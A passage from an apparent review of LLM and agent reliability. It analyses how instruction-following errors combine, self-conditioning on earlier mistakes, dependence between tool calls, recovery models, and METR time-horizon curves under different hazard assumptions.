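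Kutomanov varied the most conditions together. The terms of the fitted formula add up in log-odds, so their effects on the odds multiply. For the number of rules, a rule's place in the list and the share of words to replace, this worked about as well as more complicated versions. Adding interactions between conditions improved the fit to the existing data but did not improve forecasts for new conditions by as much.

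Text length and position in the answer did not multiply. Early in an answer, doubling the length of a long text multiplies the odds of an error by between 4 and 6, but late in an answer it makes almost no difference. The fitted curves show how far wrong multiplication would go:

| Text length | Word in the answer | Odds of an error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 274 words | 20th | 1 |
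| 274 words | 250th | 70 |
| 2,192 words | 20th | 76 |
| 2,192 words | 250th | 450 |

Multiplying 70 by 76 gives about 5,300, nearly twelve times the fitted figure. The worse of the two conditions accounts for most of the combined effect, and the other adds comparatively little, so multiplying them gives a far too pessimistic estimate for long texts.

Mittal crossed the number of constraints with the number of arithmetic problems and describes their effects as additive, but the data are too thin to show whether the effects add or multiply. For o4-mini, including three arithmetic problems multiplied the odds of breaking at least one constraint by 23 when there were three constraints and by 2.5 when there were five. If the effects multiplied, these two factors would be roughly equal. But the figure of 23 seems to depend on a single failed response in the condition without arithmetic, and each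 combination used only ten prompts in a single run.

Canaverde and colleagues varied both the number of constraints and the length of the conversation. With one constraint, the share of Gemini's replies that met it fell by about 11% over 50 turns. If three constraints each declined at that rate independently, the share of replies that met all three would fall by about 30%. The measured fall was 25%. The experiment therefore shows no sign that compliance with each constraint declines faster when a model has three to follow, as long as the user states all three at the start.

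None of these studies tests rewording together with the number of constraints, or a parallel task together with a long conversation, though deployed assistants often face both combinations. Until someone measures them, multiplying the separately measured effects gives only a rough guess, and the text-length result shows that the guess can be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The comparison with human memory

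Researchers often compare these limits with human working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it. Kutomanov traces the idea from George Miller's estimate of about seven meaningful units to Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four. Gong and colleagues found a similar limit in 2023-era ChatGPT on a standard memory test, in which the test-taker must say whether each item in a stream matches the one several steps earlier.

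The match between Miller's seven and the seven constraints at which most of GPT-5.5's responses fail is a coincidence. The same model included 99% of 5,000 keywords. Its threshold of seven depends on the difficulty of Vasileva's constraints and on the choice of 50% as the cutoff. Miller's seven also refers to what people can recall without looking, whereas a model's instructions stay in its context while it writes.

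Swain and Guttmann's handbook offers a better comparison. It shows people's error rate per item rising a hundredfold between one spoken instruction and five, but only tripling when a written list grows beyond ten items. In GPT-4o mini, going from one replacement rule to five multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.7 if nothing else changes, which is much closer to the increase for written lists. On Vasileva's harder constraints, GPT-5.5's error rate rose about tenfold from one constraint to seven, which is between the handbook's two figures.

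Research on memory may help explain why models miss instructions. People recall less when similar material competes for attention, and Kutomanov's review describes the same effect in models. Wang and Sun gave models a stream of changing values and asked for the latest value of each item. At a fixed input length, one model's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. If competition between similar items also causes missed instructions, a prompt with twenty similar rules should produce more errors than one with twenty distinct rules of equal difficulty.

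## Long chains of steps: do earlier errors cause later ones?

An agent's early mistakes stay in the text it reads before every later step. If they make further mistakes more likely, an error rate measured on separate steps will be too low for any run that already contains a mistake. Experiments show this effect clearly in models that answer without reasoning first, but the evidence from tool-using agents is weaker. In both cases, the effect does not change the share of error-free runs, because those runs contain no earlier error.

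### Carrying out a plan without having to make one

The argument that errors compound predates these experiments. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Yann LeCun used it to claim that models which write one word at a time are "doomed". That year, Dziri and colleagues argued in *Faith and Fate* that accuracy on problems such as multiplying long numbers falls quickly as the number of steps grows. But a model can fail a long problem either because it doesn't know what to do next or because it makes a mistake on a step it knows how to do.

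Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to rule out the first reason. The prompt lists the number for each of 100 words, and the user names the next word at every turn, so the model doesn't have to plan or remember any facts. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and required them to answer without writing out any working.

All but the two smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the share of error-free runs fell below half within 15 turns. Turning the step-accuracy formula round gives the average accuracy that a horizon of *H* steps implies at a success rate *s*:

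$$p = s^{1/H}$$

With *s* at one half and *H* at 15 turns, *p* is 95.5%. If *p* were a constant 99%, *H* would have been 69 turns. The error rate must therefore have risen during the first 15 turns, in runs that still had no errors.

The models remained almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers. Their accuracy slowly fell when they had to add a given number to a running total, and they did even worse when they had to combine this with the lookup. Multiplying the success rates of the separate operations would have greatly overestimated accuracy on the combined task, just as single-instruction pass rates overestimate success on prompts with many constraints.

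### Planting errors in the record

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the longer text or the model's own errors could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any loss since the first turn must come from the length of the text. Any further loss when more of the answers are wrong must come from the errors, since the length stays the same.

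Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this further drop self-conditioning. Because they chose which earlier answers were wrong, differences in difficulty between runs cannot explain it.

The planted errors did not make the next sum any harder, because adding correctly to a wrong total still counts as correct. But a model that noticed an old error and gave the true total would lose the point for that turn. This cannot explain the decline in the smaller models, which fail to add even two listed numbers in one turn without writing out their working, but it might explain some of the decline in the largest ones.

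The likely cause is that much of a model's training consists of predicting how a text will continue, and the most probable continuation of a long series of wrong answers may be another wrong answer. The same tendency to continue a pattern lets a model pick up a task from correct examples in its prompt.

Larger models completed more turns. When the history contained no errors, the largest models tested, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Planting errors in the history still lowered their accuracy, and this self-conditioning effect grew stronger with model size.

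Self-conditioning affects a run only after the first error, so it cannot have caused Qwen3-32B's limit of 15 turns, which is measured only on runs with no errors so far. After the first error, one mistake might lead to two more or to forty. The number of later errors makes no difference if a single error ruins the task, but it matters a great deal if someone can repair a few errors afterwards.

### Reasoning before answering

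The Qwen3 models did not show this effect with reasoning switched on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, may weaken its tendency to continue a text in the most probable way. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may work out each new turn afresh.

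Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. That test is less conclusive because the researchers had to write the earlier reasoning themselves and decide where to put the mistakes.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in a single turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six. The table shows the longest list that each of four reasoning models from 2025 could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column applies the formula above with *s* = 0.8.

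| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

On a test of single steps, these four models would be nearly impossible to tell apart.

### Deleting old turns

If old errors do harm, removing them from the context should help. Sinha and colleagues tested this with Gemma3 12B by keeping only the most recent turns, a method called a sliding window. The model kept up the task for longer with smaller windows.

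The method suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from the past. An agent that deleted the turn in which a customer set a spending limit would lose the limit. A sliding window removes old text along with old errors, so the experiment doesn't show which removal helped. Any gain in the length of error-free runs must have come from the shorter text, since those runs had no errors to delete.

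Asking the model to recheck its previous total at each turn worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

The researchers also read descriptions of failed agent runs and estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resemble self-conditioning. They had no successful runs for comparison, and an agent that repeats a mistake may simply not know how to do that part of the task.

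### Off-path tool calls

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for dependence between steps in more realistic work, using data from Toolathlon. In this benchmark, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. In 515 of 2,286 model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Differences in ability or difficulty cannot explain those mixed results, because the model and the task were the same.

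For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any other tool is off-path. In one example, GLM-4.6 had to create a project milestone from a data file. Its failed run matched its successful run for the first five calls. The model then fetched a web page in the wrong format and made 32 more off-path calls without writing the required file.

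Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, an off-path call raised the chance that the next one was also off-path by 22.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 20.2 to 25.2. This figure translates directly into THERP's dependence formula. If the overall rate *q* stays steady through a sequence, the two chances are

$$P(\text{off}\mid\text{off}) = c + (1-c)q \qquad\qquad P(\text{off}\mid\text{on}) = (1-c)q$$

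The difference between them is *c*, so *c* is 0.227 by Lee's estimate. That is between THERP's moderate (0.143) and high (0.5) levels, and closer to moderate. At an overall rate of 10%, this value would give 30%, compared with 14.5%, 23% and 55% for low, moderate and high dependence.

Lee's own base rate is 18.1%. It could be the rate over all calls or only the rate after an on-path call, but the ranking is the same either way:

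| Chance of a second off-path call | If 18.1% is the overall rate | If 18.1% is the rate after an on-path call |
|---|---|---|
| Zero dependence | 18.1% | 23.4% |
| Low | 22.2% | 27.2% |
| Moderate | 29.8% | 34.4% |
| **Measured** | **36.7%** | **40.8%** |
| High | 59.1% | 61.7% |

The regression compares calls within the same run, so runs that are erratic throughout don't inflate the estimate. With only about 23 pairs per run, this method tends to understate the effect by perhaps five points. Correcting for that would still leave *c* well below the high level.

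An effect of this size fades quickly. If an off-path call leads to another 41% of the time, the average streak lasts 1.7 calls, compared with 1.3 if calls were independent. At that rate, a streak of 32 would almost never occur. Something more lasting than the effect of the previous call must have kept GLM-4.6 off the path, such as a mistake about what it still had to do.

An off-path call is also not necessarily an error. It may belong to a less common but valid solution, and one subtask may need the same unusual tool several times in a row. After one off-path call, the chance of another rose by 20.7 points in successful runs and 24.7 points in failed ones, so most of the dependence has little to do with whether the run fails.

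Successful and failed runs used much the same tools through the first half, and a clear gap appeared only near the end. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift. But an agent already in trouble for another reason will also try unusual tools, so the late deviation may be a symptom of that trouble rather than a cause of failure. The comparison holds the model and task fixed, but the individual calls were not randomized the way Sinha's group randomized wrong answers. To settle the question, Lee proposes copying a run at the three-quarter point, steering one copy back to the usual tools and comparing the outcomes.

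Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This evidence has the same weakness, because a difficult file could cause both the first failure and later ones.

### Contamination and recovery

To show how recovery affects long runs, Wang and colleagues describe a run with three possible states. It can be correct, contaminated by an error that has not yet done lasting harm, or failed. At each step:

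- A correct run becomes contaminated with probability *q*.
- A contaminated run returns to the correct state with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated.
- A failed run stays failed.

Let $T_c$ be the average number of steps until failure from the correct state, and $T_x$ the average from the contaminated state. A correct run lasts $1/q$ steps on average before an error, and a contaminated run spends one step and then moves to one of the three states. This gives

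$$T_c = \frac{1}{q} + T_x \qquad\qquad T_x = 1 + rT_c + (1-r-b)T_x$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$T_c = \frac{q+b+r}{qb}$$

The average life of a run therefore increases linearly with the recovery rate. Wang and colleagues set *q* at 3% and *b* at 5% for illustration, and the table uses the same values.

| Recovery rate per step | Average steps until failure | Not failed after 100 steps | Correct after 100 steps |
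|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53 | 11% | 5% |
| 5% | 87 | 31% | 23% |
| 10% | 120 | 44% | 36% |
| 25% | 220 | 64% | 58% |
| 50% | 387 | 77% | 73% |

Whatever the recovery rate, 4.8% of runs go 100 steps without an error. The product rule therefore predicts about 5% success in every row, but with a recovery rate of 25% per step, more than half of the runs end in the correct state.

If an agent cannot recover from errors, giving it a 5% recovery rate would help as much as halving its error rate. Either change would raise its average life from 53 steps to 87. Self-conditioning would shorten the average life if an error in the record made the agent less likely to notice the problem. If recovery fell from 25% to 10% as a result, survival at 100 steps would drop from 64% to 44%, even if first errors were no more frequent.

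The model assumes that recovery is equally likely for every error, however long it has gone unnoticed. Real errors probably differ, because an agent may fix a mistyped command at once but never question a false belief about the task. Suppose half of all runs have a recovery rate of 50% and the other half have none. The average is still 25%, but only 44% of the runs survive 100 steps, compared with 64% when every run has the same rate. To make a forecast, the designer would need to know which errors the agent never repairs, as well as the measured average.

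### States that nobody can observe

In practice, an evaluator often sees only a series of successes and failures. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, try to infer the states from such a series with a hidden Markov model. It drops the usual assumption that tasks in a session succeed or fail independently. Instead, the session is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own success rate, and it may change state after every task. If state *s* has success rate $\theta_s$ and the session moves from *s* to *s′* with probability $A_{ss'}$, the chance of *n* successes in a row starting from *s* is

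$$R_s(n) = \theta_s \sum_{s'} A_{ss'}R_{s'}(n-1), \qquad R_s(1)=\theta_s$$

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 one long conversation of reading questions and another of coding problems, keeping all earlier questions and answers in the context. For Claude's reading answers, they chose a statistical model with three states, whose success rates were 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state had a 94% to 98% chance of carrying over to the next question.

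Lasting states make long streaks of success more likely. Over many questions, a session with these values would succeed on 69% of them. If successes were independent, 20 in a row would occur in 0.06% of attempts. With the three states, it happens in more than 11%, because the session spends about half its time in the best state and tends to stay there.

However, the evidence that such states exist is thin. The researchers fitted the model to the first 70% of each session and tested it on the rest. The three-state model gave the rest of Claude's reading session only 1.24 times as high a probability as the single-state model did, and the rest of GPT-5.2's coding session 1.31 times. The single-state model, which amounts to assuming independence, predicted the other two sessions better. Over all four sessions, it gave the results about three times as high a probability as the three-state model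 did.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues instead emphasise that allowing for dependence makes the reliability estimate more uncertain. For Claude's reading answers, the 95% interval was about 22 percentage points wide. But shuffling the answers, which should destroy any dependence on order, widened the interval slightly instead of narrowing it. On simulated data with no dependence, the three-state model's interval was still almost six times as wide as that of a model that assumed independence. Much of the extra uncertainty probably comes from the three-state model having more quantities to estimate.

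Weak dependence is plausible in these sessions because the questions were unrelated. The researchers caution that the results are not direct evidence of how context builds up in real use. Sessions in which each task builds on the last, as in debugging, would be a better test.

### Does correlation make failure exponentially worse?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) claim in *Beyond pass@1* that earlier errors do cause later ones. They argue that if each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and failures on different steps have a positive correlation $\rho$, a task of *T* steps fails with probability at least of the order of $\varepsilon e^{\rho T}$. They conclude that developers should prioritize reducing the correlation.

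The formula cannot be right, because it grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1. There is also a much lower ceiling. However the errors depend on one another, the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{at least one error}) \le T\varepsilon$$

A run of 50 steps, each with a 1% error rate, can fail at most 50% of the time. It would fail 39.5% of the time if errors were independent and 1% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

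As with THERP's chains of essential steps, positive dependence makes perfect runs more common when each step's error rate is fixed. Suppose that the average error rate is always *q* and that dependence has strength *c*, as in the comparison with THERP. The error rate after a correct step is then $q(1-c)$, and the chance of *n* correct steps is

$$(1-q)\,[1-q(1-c)]^{\,n-1}$$

The second column of the table applies this to 100 steps with an average error rate of 1%. In the third column, the error rate after a correct step is instead 1%, and each error raises the rate on the next step.

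| Dependence | Perfect runs, average error rate fixed | Errors per run, rate after a correct step fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36.6% | 1.0 |
| Low | 38.5% | 1.05 |
| Moderate | 42.2% | 1.2 |
| Lee's estimate | 45.9% | 1.3 |
| High | 60.3% | 2.0 |

In the third column, 36.6% of runs are perfect at every level of dependence, but the remaining runs contain more errors as dependence increases. Self-conditioning causes these extra errors by raising the error rate after a mistake, and the correlation between errors is a by-product of that increase.

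Khanal and colleagues start their derivation by correctly observing that positively correlated errors make the error count vary more from run to run. But if the average count stays the same, more variation means that some runs have many errors while more runs have none.

The researchers' evidence comes from ten models attempting 396 tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, which take people up to five minutes. The researchers treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long, so they predict a success rate of 0.758 to the fourth power, or 33.0%. The measured rate was 22.2%, and they attribute the shortfall to correlated errors. But correlation alone would have raised the measured rate above the prediction, so the shortfall suggests that the longer tasks had higher error rates.

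Qwen3 30B is also unusual. The same calculation gives too low a forecast for eight of the ten models. DeepSeek V3 completed 84.8% of the long tasks against a forecast of 74.5%, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model completed 62.6% against 29.5%. The exponent of four is a rough guess, and the long tasks were different tasks from the short ones, so these comparisons cannot measure the correlation in either direction.

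Khanal and colleagues also found that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first subtask in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% on the longest. They call this a direct sign of correlated errors, but it could equally mean that the first part of a long task is harder. To show that errors depend on earlier ones, they would need to compare the error rate on the same step after a success and after a failure.

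Their advice to train models for lower correlation between errors could therefore reduce the number of perfect runs, because errors would be spread more evenly across runs if the average error rate stayed the same. Training a model to make fewer errors after a mistake, or to detect and undo the mistake, would help without reducing that number.

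## Success rates on short and long tasks: is the hazard rate constant?

One agent may take ten actions to do a job that takes another a hundred, so many researchers measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it instead of by the number of steps. On this measure, success falls more slowly with length than it would if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of work. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that agents grow more reliable as they work.

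### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurements are METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates an agent's 50% time horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length.
2. The agent attempts each task about six times, and a program scores the results.
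3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the length *t*, with two fitted numbers for each agent:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite that METR used until mid-2026 had 228 tasks, with about four human attempts at each, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

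A ten-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. METR's long tasks are jobs such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them among a thousand workers. The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues wouldn't count as a long task either, however many steps it had.

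METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses a new suite with longer tasks because the old one had become too easy. METR (2026) had warned in January that the old suite contained relatively few tasks too hard for the newest models, and it later labelled all readings above 16 hours unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarises the new report as finding that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

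Time horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

The human completion times are another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

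### A half-life for agents

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls with length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, its success rate falls exponentially, as the number of undecayed atoms does in a radioactive sample. The 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is then a half-life:

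$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

If the hazard rate is constant, the product rule applies to minutes as it does to steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Dividing the task differently doesn't change the result, since one 60-minute task carries the same total risk as six 10-minute tasks.

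The model also gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

$$T_p = T_{50}\times\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700.

Ord compared the exponential curve with METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, despite having one adjustable parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, fairly close to the 0.32 that the exponential curve predicts. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 is considerably further from it. METR reads both horizons off its fitted curve, so neither ratio is observed directly.

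Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes. The second inference doesn't follow, because a constant hazard is compatible with frequent recovery. In the three-state model of Wang and colleagues, the chance of failing at the next step settles to a constant whatever the recovery rate. With their illustrative values, that constant is about 3% per step if the agent never recovers and about 0.5% if a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

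In the web version of the essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds a result that holds for any shape of the curve. Every horizon lengthens by the same factor if and only if the hazard falls by that factor at every point in a task. In METR's early data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Newer agents therefore seem to have had a lower hazard throughout, rather than an advantage confined to long tasks or short ones.

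### A hazard that falls

Ord offered the constant hazard as a default that evidence could overturn, and within a year it did. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for the lifetimes of machines and patients. It adds a shape parameter *k* to the exponential:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. The hazard rises with time when *k* is above 1 and falls when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Each time the elapsed task length doubles, the hazard drops by 24% at a *k* of 0.6 and by 35% at 0.37.

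A formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would have proved little. But in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated 4 February 2026, Ord found that every agent's estimated shape parameter was significantly below 1, and concluded that agents probably have no half-life. The shape parameter had changed little from older models to newer ones. Progress had come from the other parameter, which lowers the hazard throughout a task.

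The human figure fits a pattern Ord had noticed in 2025. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would succeed on 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.37 gives 22%. This may be because people are better at repairing their own mistakes. But METR's human curve also pools people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

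Estimates for single agents are noisy. Claude Opus 4.5 had an exceptionally long 50% horizon but an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its shape parameter to be closer to the human value. Instead, the estimate was similar to those of other agents, and Ord could not explain why.

### Three curves for a ten-hour agent

METR's logistic regression is itself a survival curve, which statisticians call log-logistic:

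$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{b}}$$

Ord reports that the log-logistic fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. The table shows all three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The log-logistic column uses *b* = 1.13, the slope that reproduces Ord's factor of twenty.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
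| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 31% |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 17% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 10 minutes |

If the hazard rate falls during a task, an agent with a given 50% horizon succeeds more often on tasks beyond that horizon, and less often on shorter ones, than it would with a constant hazard rate. The Weibull figures are therefore encouraging for an operator who wants an agent to attempt week-long projects and can discard the failures. An operator who needs 99% reliability could trust the agent only with very short tasks.

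Even the factor of twenty is uncertain. GPT-5's two horizons imply a slope of about 0.81, which would put the ten-hour agent's 99% horizon at about two minutes, four times the Weibull figure. The Weibull curve also gives absurd results when extrapolated far enough, such as a 99% horizon of 0.4 seconds for a person with a ten-hour horizon and a shape parameter of 0.37.

Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but regards 99% horizons as very uncertain. METR doesn't publish them. To estimate them, it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to obtain. A few faulty tasks would also distort the estimate, because no agent can reach 99% if one task in a hundred is impossible.

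Tasks of moderate length could still narrow the choice among the three curves. On ten-minute tasks, the ten-hour agent should succeed 94% of the time under the Weibull curve and about 99% under the other two. Over 200 such tasks, that would be about 12 failures under the Weibull curve and about two under the others. The 200 tasks need to be different, because repeating a few tasks many times would mostly show whether those tasks are easy.

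The curves also imply different waits between agents succeeding at tasks of a given length 50% of the time and 99% of the time. Ord estimated in 2025 that this wait is about four years, assuming a doubling time of seven months and a constant hazard, which puts the 99% horizon 6.1 doublings behind the 50% horizon. At the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the wait falls to 22 months. With a Weibull shape of 0.6, the gap is 10.2 doublings, and the wait at the same pace is about three years.

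### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A shape below 1 suggests that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. But METR's curve compares the final results of runs on different tasks, some short and some long, so it doesn't show how risk changes during a run. If some tasks are riskier per hour than others, the curve will flatten even if no agent improves during a run. Ord pointed this out in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

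In a hypothetical task suite, half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 4.5 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 30 hours. The hazard rate is constant within each group.

| Length of task | Hard tasks completed | Easy tasks completed | All tasks completed | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 21% | 79% | 50% | 50% | 5.1% |
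| 20 hours | 5% | 63% | 34% | 35% | 3.2% |
| 40 hours | 0.2% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 2.4% |

The combined success rates are almost the same as the Weibull ones. The apparent hazard starts at 8.9% per hour and falls because runs on hard tasks fail sooner. These make up half of all runs at the start but only 7% of those still going after 20 hours, so the figures from then on mostly describe easy tasks.

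A mixture of two kinds of task does not reproduce the whole Weibull curve. For one-hour tasks, the mixture gives a success rate of 92% and the Weibull gives 84%, so a closer match would need some very hard tasks that models fail almost immediately. With enough kinds of task, the match can be exact, because every Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1 is identical to some mixture of exponentials. We therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations using success rates at different task lengths, however many tasks METR adds.

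The tasks vary here, but the model does not. METR fits each agent separately, which avoids the pooling of strong and weak models that distorted the forecasts for multi-constraint prompts.

The distinction matters when designing an agent. If the agent itself becomes more reliable as it works, restarting it halfway with a fresh context loses that gain. If the curve comes from a mixture, restarting doesn't reduce reliability, provided the new run receives everything it needs. The distinction also matters when predicting whether an agent will complete a particular job. In the example, the suite's average success rate for a 20-hour task is 34%, but any one job has either a 5% or a 63% chance of success.

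### Repeating the same task

Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks differ. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task near the horizon had an even chance of success, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time.

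At ten hours, the two kinds of task in the example have success rates of 21% and 79%. With those rates, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail on only about 24% of tasks, but METR found such agreement on about two-thirds. Real tasks must therefore differ from each other more than the two kinds in the example do.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same across METR's whole data set, which covers 26 models. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83% were. The expected figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model. The excess shows that much of what determines success is something other than task length.

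Human reliability analysts who stress context would have expected this. A task that an agent fails six times out of six looks more like one of ATHEANA's error-forcing contexts than like bad luck. The task may require a skill that the agent lacks, or its instructions may mislead the agent in the same way on every run.

Unanimous results show that tasks differ, but they do not show that the hazard is constant within each task. To test that, an experimenter would have to run one long task many times and record when each run went irrecoverably wrong. If failures came at a steady rate among the runs still on course, the hazard on that task would be constant. A declining rate would support the idea that agents settle in. If failures clustered at one difficult step, no smooth curve would describe the task. METR's final scores do not record when runs failed, but milestones with their own checks would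 give approximate times.

### When human time is the wrong unit

All three curves are based on the assumption that an extra minute of human work adds risk for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty for AI from the results of all 26 models and comparing it with how long the task takes a human. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

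A constant hazard per minute cannot produce that plateau. An agent that completes 90% of two-minute tasks would complete only 21% of 30-minute tasks under a constant hazard, and 59% under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6. In METR's suite, however, two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the plateau, predictions for tasks left out of the fit improved on all 12 of their measures, with the largest gains for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

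The kind of work also matters. Khanal and colleagues gave ten open models 396 tasks, split evenly between software engineering, web research and document processing, and the study comprised 23,392 runs. The table shows the average share of each task that the models completed, with more important parts weighted more heavily.

| Time a person needs | Software | Web research | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
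| Up to 5 minutes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 2 hours or more | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Software scores fell by half, while document scores barely moved. These are partial scores, so they can't be used in a survival curve, but they show how much a single curve for all work would hide the difference between software and document tasks. The software decline may be partly due to the test's budget of 120,000 input tokens per run, which a long job in a large codebase would exhaust sooner than a short one.

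Khanal and colleagues offer a good explanation for the flat document scores. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, whereas software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. A person has to read every page, but an agent can load a file in one call. If each call succeeded 98% of the time, a document task with six calls would finish without a failed call in 89% of runs, and a software task with twenty calls would do so in 67%.

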